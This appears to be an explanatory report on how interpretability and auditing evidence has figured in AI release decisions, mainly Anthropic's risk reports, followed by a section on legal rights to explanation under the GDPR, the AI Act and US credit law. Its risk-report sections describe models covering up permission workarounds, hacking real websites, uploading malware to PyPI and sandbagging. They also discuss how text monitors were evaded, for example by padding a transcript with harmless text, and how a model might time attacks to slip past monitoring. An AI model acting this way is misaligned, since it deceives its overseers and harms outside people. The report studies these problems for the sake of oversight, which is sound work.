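Almost all of this evidence comes from model organisms, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than an unintended one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the original models, using text unrelated to the planted behaviour. An AI agent that could see the differences was much better at working out the purpose of the extra training than agents that could see only the models' outputs.

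The internal tools did well on this test because the training had concentrated on one thing, which left very clear traces. A flaw that arose during a company's ordinary training, where the data and goals are far more varied, would probably leave much weaker and more scattered traces, so the test may not show that the tools would find it. There might also be no earlier version of the model that lacks the flaw and is otherwise similar enough for a useful comparison.

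Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily inspection can find it. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the quirk was still far easier to identify in some models than in others. A tool that answers questions about a model's activations identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16.3% when other models picked up the quirk by learning from these models' outputs. Quirks that the researchers worked into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, were also among the hardest to find.

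Model organisms can make auditing look too hard as well as too easy. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that careless training can damage a model's general abilities, so that it repeats itself or can no longer give reasons for its decisions. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method. One simple tool for inspecting a model's internals tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of the disappointing results in *Pando* may therefore come from damaged models rather than weak tools.

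The sandbagging game could also make detection look harder or easier than it would be in practice. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about doing it. A model that chose to sandbag might reveal its reasons in its chain of thought, which would make it easier to catch. But it might also adapt when someone tried to draw out its real abilities, which would make it harder to catch.

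The success of output-only tools may not carry over to released models either. Companies put far more effort into how a commercial model presents itself than researchers put into a model organism. If that effort teaches a model to sound trustworthy whatever its aims, questioning it will work less well than it did in AuditBench, and internal evidence will be relatively more useful.

Researchers do not agree on what would count as a realistic example of deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. It gives the example of a dog that whines at the door and, once let out, plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door open. A model trained to misbehave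 when it sees a certain phrase may likewise be following a reflex, and a detector that works on such a model may miss deception that is planned.

Smith and colleagues considered looking for deception that arises without anyone planting it. Such cases are more natural but harder to label, because an apparently deceptive act usually has several innocent explanations. Auditors therefore have reliable labels mainly for flaws that someone planted deliberately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a model a company is about to release comes with no such labels.

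Other kinds of flaw are easier to confirm, and researchers have begun to test methods on flaws that nobody planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test whether a model already has a suspected behaviour by giving it a small amount of training on examples of that behaviour. The method worked on model organisms and also revealed naturally occurring behaviours in publicly available models. Auditors have to suspect the behaviour but do not have to know what situation triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

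Until researchers have many natural cases, developers should work out what a clean result means for a range of detection rates. AuditBench gives a rough idea of how wide that range should be. On the easiest group of models, the best tool led the agent to the hidden behaviour in 86.6% of runs. With that detection rate and 10% false alarms, a clean result would lower a 5% chance of hidden behaviour to about 0.8%. On the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, with the same false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 4.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods produces models closest in difficulty to the future frontier models that auditors will face.

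## How internal evidence has figured in release decisions

Developers release models without knowing how many hidden aims their inspections would have missed, and they still have to decide how far to rely on internal evidence. In Anthropic's published risk assessments, which show one company's approach in some detail, internal evidence has mostly played a supporting role. Anthropic has mainly argued that its models were bad at keeping secrets, that they behaved well in everyday use, and that people and other models were checking their work.

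### An assessment of models already in use

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial run of the argument it expected to need for more dangerous models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low, though not completely negligible. They focused on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing.

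Anthropic called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because it was estimating the existing level of risk, not arguing that the risk was below a limit set in advance. The distinction matters a great deal for a release decision, because an estimate can come out higher or lower but can't fail as a safety case can. The models were also already in public use, so a bad finding could at most have led Anthropic to withdraw them.

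Anthropic (2025) built its case on three claims. The first two were that Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks and poor at deception on such tasks. A developer can support claims like these without knowing much about the model's internals, as long as the model isn't sandbagging. The third claim, of which Anthropic was moderately confident, was that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic did not think these general claims were enough, so it also examined the most likely forms of sabotage one by one.

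A team from Anthropic and another from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the assessment. Both saw additional evidence and agreed with the rating, but had doubts about some of the arguments. The exercise led Anthropic to change its training so that models' written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor. People can use this kind of evidence without interpretability tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also meant the assessment to cover future models within a certain scope, which gave it some bearing on later releases.

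Internal evidence had a more visible role with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* set out what the company expected based on earlier models and training, presented the results of an alignment assessment, and then argued that the model was unable to undermine that assessment. According to Upstox, Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about whether it was being tested, and suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, generally for the better. The tool that turns activations into sentences had also shown that the model sometimes recognised tests without saying so.

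These findings were a reason to doubt Anthropic's test results. In response, the company cited improvements in its testing, its "complementary use of interpretability tools" and the model's behaviour in a trial with real users, and it released the model. Internal evidence therefore helped reveal the problem and was also part of Anthropic's stated reason for not being too worried about it.

### Two decisions about Mythos Preview

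The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much more capable, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two decisions about it. The first was whether staff could use an early version widely internally. Anthropic was worried enough about damage to its systems that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review beforehand. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

The second decision, which Anthropic announced in April, was not to make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, so the company gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, had not required the restriction.

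The strongest restriction was sensibly based on tests of what the model could do. The card also has about 30 pages on the model's internals, but no finding about the model's goals would have made it safe to give everyone such a capable hacking tool, because criminals could misuse it even if its goals were good.

The earlier decision, to let staff use Mythos Preview, may have mattered more for the risk that the model itself would do harm. Staff had been using it for six weeks by the time Anthropic published its assessment on 7 April. One day is very little time to study a model's internals, particularly with methods that can take hours for a single prompt.

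### What "further reassured" refers to

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the card, appeals to interpretability most directly in a single sentence, where Anthropic writes that it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of white-box investigation it has done on recent models. The sentence is part of an argument about the models before Mythos Preview, so it is not a verdict on Mythos Preview itself.

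Anthropic noted that people had used Opus 4.6 and its predecessors heavily without seeing signs of a hidden dangerous goal. A very cautious model might have such a goal and show no signs of it, because it would act only when it was sure it wouldn't be caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because they were poor at hiding things, and the internal evidence added to its confidence. It then inferred that Mythos Preview, which was trained in a similar way, probably didn't have such a goal either.

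The internal evidence therefore bears on the decision only indirectly, by supporting a claim about earlier models that in turn supports an expectation about the new one. Anthropic gave the inference from earlier models to the new one less weight than it had before, because the jump in capability was larger than usual. The rating would probably have been the same without the white-box work.

### Turning down the suspicion of a test

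Anthropic also gathered internal evidence about Mythos Preview itself by suppressing the patterns of activity associated with recognising a test and repeating its automated audits, as it had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) and to help with misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

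Anthropic takes this negative result as some evidence that the model was not concealing dangerous tendencies during tests. That is a fair reading, since deception and power-seeking are the tendencies most relevant to its main worry, a model that abuses its access inside the company. But the strength of this evidence depends on how well steering can reveal such tendencies, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would do so reliably. It also did not use steering in its most realistic tests, where Mythos Preview had real tools and sometimes copies of the company's own code.

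Anthropic addressed evaluation awareness mainly with records of staff using the model for real work. It calls these data "inherently immune" to the problem. That is slightly too strong, because although the data show how the model behaves in real use, a model that knows it is being tried out may behave better than it will later. Anthropic also notes that everyday work is less varied and less adversarial than deliberate tests, so it relied on audits and steering for more unusual situations.

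The steering result counted in favour of release because it was the second of two reasons to think evaluation awareness had not spoiled the assessment. A large rise in deception would presumably have lowered Anthropic's confidence. But in discussing the result, Anthropic describes the effects only as "modest" or "limited" and does not say what size would have been too large.

The result also has a place in a broader argument. Anthropic had found no evidence of a hidden goal, and considered three possible explanations:

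- The model has no unknown dangerous tendencies.
- It has some, and hid them.
- It has some, but the tests and trial use never brought them out clearly enough to notice.

Anthropic thinks the first possibility is by far the most likely. It rejects the second with moderate confidence, because Mythos Preview seemed unable to keep secrets reliably or to do enough reasoning without writing it down. It again cites the record of real use as evidence against the third.

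The evidence about secrecy also has problems. Because of a technical error, the reward in 8% of training episodes took the model's written reasoning into account, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Mythos Preview also sometimes completed secret side tasks undetected while writing long chains of thought, which no earlier model had managed. When researchers told it to attempt only tasks it was confident of getting away with, it chose just one and escaped detection in about 35% of attempts. Anthropic considers these abilities low in absolute terms. As they grow, the company will need a way to rule out the second explanation without relying on the model being bad at secrecy, and this is where better tools for examining the model's internals would help most.

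Anthropic had a specific warning about the third explanation. Its researchers had trained a model organism to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. Their audit missed this behaviour, although audits had succeeded in all three earlier exercises. Anthropic replied that its monitoring of training would have detected the data that taught the behaviour, and that a similar flaw in Mythos Preview would do no harm unless staff began using the model in a new way. This is only limited reassurance, since companies often give their models new tools. The failure did not change the rating, but it does justify putting less weight on a clean audit.

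### Signs that the model knew it was breaking rules

Internal evidence was more informative about a problem that Anthropic already knew about. Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get around technical obstacles. In fewer than two in a million of its responses, it was dishonest about what it had done or made it harder to notice. All the severe cases involved earlier versions of the model.

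Researchers examined the model's internals during some of these incidents, including one in which it had covered up a way around its permissions and another in which it had covered up its access to the correct answer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the findings, reports that features connected with avoiding suspicion were active even when the model's written reasoning left it unclear whether it understood what it was doing. The summary concludes that the model was aware of its own deception.

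That may be right, but a feature for avoiding suspicion might also activate when a model merely detects that an innocent step could look bad.

The experiments on destructive actions provide stronger evidence, because researchers used steering to strengthen patterns and recorded what the model did. Strengthening patterns for peaceful and relaxed moods made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. Strengthening patterns for frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or perfectionist character made these actions less common. A developer might easily have assumed the opposite and trained the model to be calmer to prevent reckless behaviour.

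This evidence explained a known fault without showing that it was part of something worse. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the behaviour was connected to a hidden goal, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". That assessment depends heavily on the model having no purpose of its own, so the rating would have been much harder to keep if researchers had found the model breaking rules to serve one.

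### What the rating rested on

To estimate the risk, Anthropic assessed how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt was to succeed. It examined six routes to serious harm and rated each reason for thinking a route was unlikely.

| Route to harm | The model probably would not try | Other reasons for reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Moderate | People check its work (moderate); monitoring (weak); training rewards good work on similar tasks (weak) |
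| Tampering with a few important experiments | Moderate | Monitoring (moderate); people check its work (weak) |
| Leaving backdoors in code | Moderate | Monitoring (moderate); other security (moderate) |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Data review and monitoring (weak); better safeguards later (weak) |
| Escaping and operating independently | Moderate | Limited stakes (moderate); internal monitoring (weak); security on the model's weights (weak) |
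| Running secretly inside the company | Weak, but moderate for harmful use | Monitoring (weak); checks on computing use (weak) |

Anthropic rated 11 of these 21 reasons moderate, 10 weak and none strong. None of them is a finding about the model's internals. Interpretability contributes only to the second column, as one source of evidence alongside audits, training data, trial use and experience with earlier models.

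Anthropic's monitoring of everyday use also differed from the monitoring in Grosse's sketch, which would have raised an alarm when certain features became active. Anthropic instead had Claude Opus 4.6 read what Mythos Preview wrote, including its chain of thought. Anthropic did monitor internal activations on a large scale, but on transcripts from training.

The text monitors had serious weaknesses. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking them. The newer version blocked about three-quarters of the moderate-effort strategies but caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. On one set of difficult cases, it caught 87% of the harmful transcripts, but only 32% when researchers added 200,000 tokens of harmless text on each side of the harmful part. Anthropic points out that its monitors check a long session many times in practice, so the 32% figure is probably too pessimistic.

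Anthropic also argued that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose the model has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each one with probability *p*. To make exactly one attack as likely as possible, it should choose *p* = 1/*n*. When *n* is large, the chances are then roughly:

- no attack: 37%
- exactly one attack: 37%
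- two or more attacks: 26%

Anthropic notes that even in this case the model would more likely than not (63%) attack either never or at least twice. But the cases with no attack don't bear on whether the monitors would catch a model that does attack. If there is at least one attack, the chance that there is exactly one is 0.37/0.63, or about 58%. That chance would be even higher for a model with a lower attack rate, though a higher rate would give the monitors more chances. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could choose its rate so precisely, and it may be right that the model would attack repeatedly, but this calculation does not show that. If the monitors may get only one chance, it matters more whether the model would attack in the first place.

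### The higher rating in August

Anthropic published its next full assessment on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most press coverage focused on the misalignment rating, which had risen from "very low" to "low" since February. These labels can change without any new evidence. On 25 June, for example, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for another model, Fable 5, from "low" to "very low".

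The August assessment mainly concerned Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only internally, so the evidence about it was relevant to a decision about internal use rather than a public release.

No alarming discovery inside a model seems to have caused the higher rating. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that Anthropic thought its argument supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The argument divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part,

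expected harm = chance of the misalignment × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they are probably bad at acting or reasoning in secret. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because if a model is bad at secrecy, audits would probably reveal a dangerous goal and monitors would probably stop the model from acting on one.

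Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a dangerous goal is 1% and that safeguards would miss 10% of the resulting harm, for a product of 0.1%. If the model is better at secrecy than Anthropic thinks, both numbers could be too low. With a 5% chance of a dangerous goal and safeguards that miss half the harm, the product is 2.5%, or 25 times as high. Anthropic acknowledges that if its first claim failed, many of its other claims would too.

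Some internal evidence supports this first claim. A model with strong covert abilities might hide them in tests, but thezvi considers the sentences produced by the activation-reading tool some reassurance that this isn't happening. Internal findings could also contribute to the alignment assessment, which Anthropic cites as one of four reasons to think unknown, widespread misalignment is very unlikely. In both cases, internal findings help Anthropic decide how much to trust its other evidence.

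Internals are far more central to Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which applies to computations inside the model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it clearly objectionable. Anthropic adds that such understanding might require interpretability tools that do not exist yet. Harmful scheming therefore counts as misalignment even if the model never writes it down and the output looks innocent.

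This definition is good because it covers the case that worries people who distrust behavioural tests. But it also means Anthropic cannot directly measure misaligned computations. It has to infer their absence largely from behaviour, training records and the model's apparent inability to hide things.

thezvi agrees with the overall rating but doubts several of the arguments for it, especially Anthropic's claim that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. If a model is dangerous, thezvi argues, evaluation awareness undermines them much more. This is an important point, because Anthropic needs to know how well its tests would work on a dangerous model. Anthropic does list greater evaluation awareness than it believes among the main limitations of its assessment.

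thezvi is also sceptical that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved badly. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it went back over its records, after similar trouble at OpenAI. Better interpretability would not have solved this problem, because nobody was looking at what the models had done.

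### A model that claimed to be in a simulation

Other evidence about Mythos 5 came from outside Anthropic, in a UK AI Security Institute test of the model's hacking ability. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

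In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic was most concerned about one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation. But the environment contained clear evidence that the internet was real, and Anthropic thought the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this.

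Developers usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. In this case, a model behaved badly while insisting that it was being tested. If it believed this, its behaviour might be poor evidence of what it would do when it knew the consequences were real. If it did not, its written reasoning was misleading, and the behaviour is much more worrying.

Anthropic investigated by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. In the steering test on Mythos Preview, researchers suppressed the model's suspicion of a test internally instead of changing the evidence it was given. Editing the transcript requires no interpretability and is easier for other people to check, and Anthropic published the transcript so that they could. It still does not reveal what the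 model believed during the original run, which internal tools might help to determine.

### How METR judged the evidence

METR has reviewed several of these assessments, and usually agreed with the rating more than with the argument for it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR read an unredacted version of the assessment of Opus 4.6. The reviewers found that it generally represented the evidence clearly, but thought some parts would benefit from more analysis.

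The October review of the misalignment part of the August assessment was much more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

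Anthropic found little sign of dangerous goals, but its reviewers doubted that it would have found them if they were there. This resembles the worry about inspections with an unknown detection rate. If the reviewers are right, the internal evidence did little to justify the low risk rating, and a more capable model with the same results should get a higher one.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the document can check whether an argument follows from the findings it cites. They would need the experimental data or access to the model to check the findings themselves, for example whether a steering experiment used a suitable control.

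METR had far more access to non-public data when it examined a different part of the same assessment, on whether AI was speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. METR could raise this possibility because Anthropic had set the threshold in advance. Anthropic could also set a threshold in advance for an internal measurement, such as the effect of suppressing evaluation awareness.

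### Other developers

Comparisons with other companies are harder, partly because those companies have made different kinds of argument. When Anthropic published its pilot report in 2025, Bowman and colleagues knew of no similar document from another leading developer. Google DeepMind has since made a safety case that a model is unable to scheme, which outside reviewers examined in April 2026. This resembles Anthropic's argument that its models are bad at secrecy. Internal evidence has a narrow but useful role in such an argument, which is to check that the model is not deliberately underperforming on tests of its ability.

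The choice also affects how long an argument will hold. A developer that relies on its models' inability to scheme will need a new argument once they become good at it. A developer that relies on reading the chain of thought has a similar problem if newer models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor. Evidence about a model's goals would avoid these problems, but it is the hardest to get.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. Internal use is a better basis for comparison than public releases, because companies can give their newest models a great deal of access before anyone outside can use them. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely during that month.

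Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Internal evidence could help settle this, but only if companies fully described their methods and said beforehand what result would count against the model.

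Cotra also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which their models had misbehaved.

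## What laws on explanation ask for

People who are turned down for a loan often learn little more than that, though the law in Europe and the United States entitles them to know more. The rules mostly require a short, true statement of which facts about the person led to the decision. A full account of the model's mechanism usually wouldn't meet this requirement. The required statement is a causal explanation, but a much shallower one than interpretability researchers look for, and it need not argue that the decision was right.

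### The provisions of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

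Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask an organisation whether it makes such decisions about them and, if it does, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them.

Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The closest wording is in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding by themselves.

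Article 22 does require a company to justify fully automating its decisions. If none of the exceptions applies, the company may not do so, however well it can explain the decisions. But a company with an excellent justification for using a machine to decide could still wrongly refuse a particular applicant.

### Did the GDPR create a right to explanation?

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR required only a general explanation of how a system works, which a company can give before making any decisions. They distinguished this from an explanation of a particular decision, which has to come afterwards.

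The researchers based their case on the text and its history. Article 22 lists the safeguards people must have, and explanation is not among them. Legislators considered including it there but left it in the recital. The wording of Article 15(1)(h) also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what a company must tell people when it obtains their data. There is usually no decision to explain at that point, so Wachter and colleagues inferred that the same words in Article 15 could not refer to a decision either. They did not welcome this result, and suggested ways to add a real right to explanation.

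Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information has to be meaningful to the person receiving it, who probably has no technical training. At a minimum, it should help them use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision, which is hard to do without knowing what the decision was based on. Selbst and Powles also doubted that an explanation of how a system works in general could be separated from an explanation of a particular decision. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, anyone with a full description of the program and a person's data can work out what it decided about that person.

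That last argument works well for a model like the invented loan model, whose rule fits on one line. It is much less helpful for a large network, because someone could calculate the output from billions of numbers and still not know why the network refused the loan. Selbst and Powles's argument about purpose is stronger, and is the one that later persuaded the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

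### Who makes the decision?

The Court had to decide who owes an explanation before it considered what one must contain. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused credit to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data the score was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

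In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency and not just on the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. SCHUFA, the credit agency, knew how it had calculated the score but said that it had not decided anything. If the Court had accepted this, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender had made the decision without knowing how the score was calculated.

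This matters for AI because many organisations buy predictions from companies whose models they cannot inspect. The judgment also makes it harder to avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. But "draws strongly" is vague. It probably covers a bank whose staff overrule one score in a hundred, but might not cover one whose staff overrule a third of them. The judgment left open how much a credit agency must disclose about its logic, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

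### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

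The agency had given CK little useful information. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The agency disclosed nothing further, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

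CK challenged the city's refusal in court, and the Viennese court asked an expert what the agency would have to provide. The expert's answer was demanding:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

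The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. With that list, CK could have checked whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. It relied partly on Recital 71 and partly on the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their views and contest the decision. The agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, and why the result differed from what it had told her. Companies therefore cannot meet this duty by describing their systems only in general terms.

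But the Court did not require everything on the expert's list. It held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from providing it.

The Court also suggested that a simpler explanation might be enough, one that tells people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. A company can work this out by rerunning its model with different data, without looking inside the model.

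This seems a sensible solution, because a statement like that can be brief and true of the model. It also leaves the company a lot of choice. If a score depends on ten facts, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations that the company could vary. It could truthfully tell CK that a higher income would have got her the contract and leave out that a different address would have done so too. The duty to make clear which data it used should prevent the worst omissions, but a list of data does not show how much each item mattered.

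### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy. The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance.

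This procedure can use detailed technical evidence that does not belong in the explanation itself. CK would have found it very hard to check whether the agency's account was true, but an expert working for a judge might be able to, especially with access to the model. If the agency said the score depended on her income, and the expert found that the model mainly used her address, the agency would not have explained the procedure it actually applied.

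### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, even after the SCHUFA judgment interpreted that phrase broadly. The EU's AI Act adds a right for people affected by decisions in which a human may have played a real part. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, they can ask the deployer (the organisation that used the system) for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

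The right covers only systems for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education, access to essential services and assessments of creditworthiness. Critical infrastructure systems are also on that list, but Article 86 excludes them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so a person with a claim under the GDPR would normally use that instead. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for these reasons.

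It is unclear what counts as the "main elements" of a decision. Suppose a bank employee sees a low score, reads the applicant's file and refuses a loan because the business plan looks weak. An explanation of the score would leave out the employee's reason, so the bank should presumably explain both the score and the reason. Article 86 therefore comes closer than the GDPR to requiring reasons and not just causes. But the bank would only have to state its motivating reason, the one it acted on, and would not have to show that the reason was good.

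BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer organisations, argues for a more demanding interpretation. BEUC wants explanations that let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight, and then complain to a regulator. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who points out that what transparency should cover often depends on people's other rights. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors a company used. This is a good principle, but it would mostly lead people to a company's records and procedures. Studying a model's circuits would not reveal, for example, that the employee assigned to check each decision had four seconds to do it.

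The date Article 86 takes effect is unclear. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and nothing postponed Article 86 itself. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

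Under a transitional rule in the amended Act, operators of a high-risk system that was already on the market before the new date are generally covered only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. No system in use today can have met that condition. On the most natural reading, Article 86 is therefore formally in force but will be of little use to anyone before December 2027. A private lender that keeps an old system unchanged might avoid it for longer. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply.

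The GDPR right applies in the meantime, though it could change too. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its wider reform package. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, usd expects agreement on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027.

### Refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The rule, which long predates concerns about neural networks, applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so it avoids the difficulty in European law of deciding which decisions count as solely automated. However, it covers only credit.

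A lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

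Regulation B therefore requires a causal explanation but openly requires no justification, so the applicant learns that the car affected the decision but not whether it should have.

Choosing the principal reasons is harder than it sounds. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a points system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose an applicant's two weakest factors look like this:

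| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Time at current address | 5 | 20 | 12 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 8 points short on income and 15 short on time at the address, so time at the address comes first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 12 and 7, so income comes first. Neither answer is false. The lender fully understands the calculation, but the answer still depends on which comparison it makes. A lender using a neural network faces the same choice and also has to find a reliable way to divide the score among factors that may interact.

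### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

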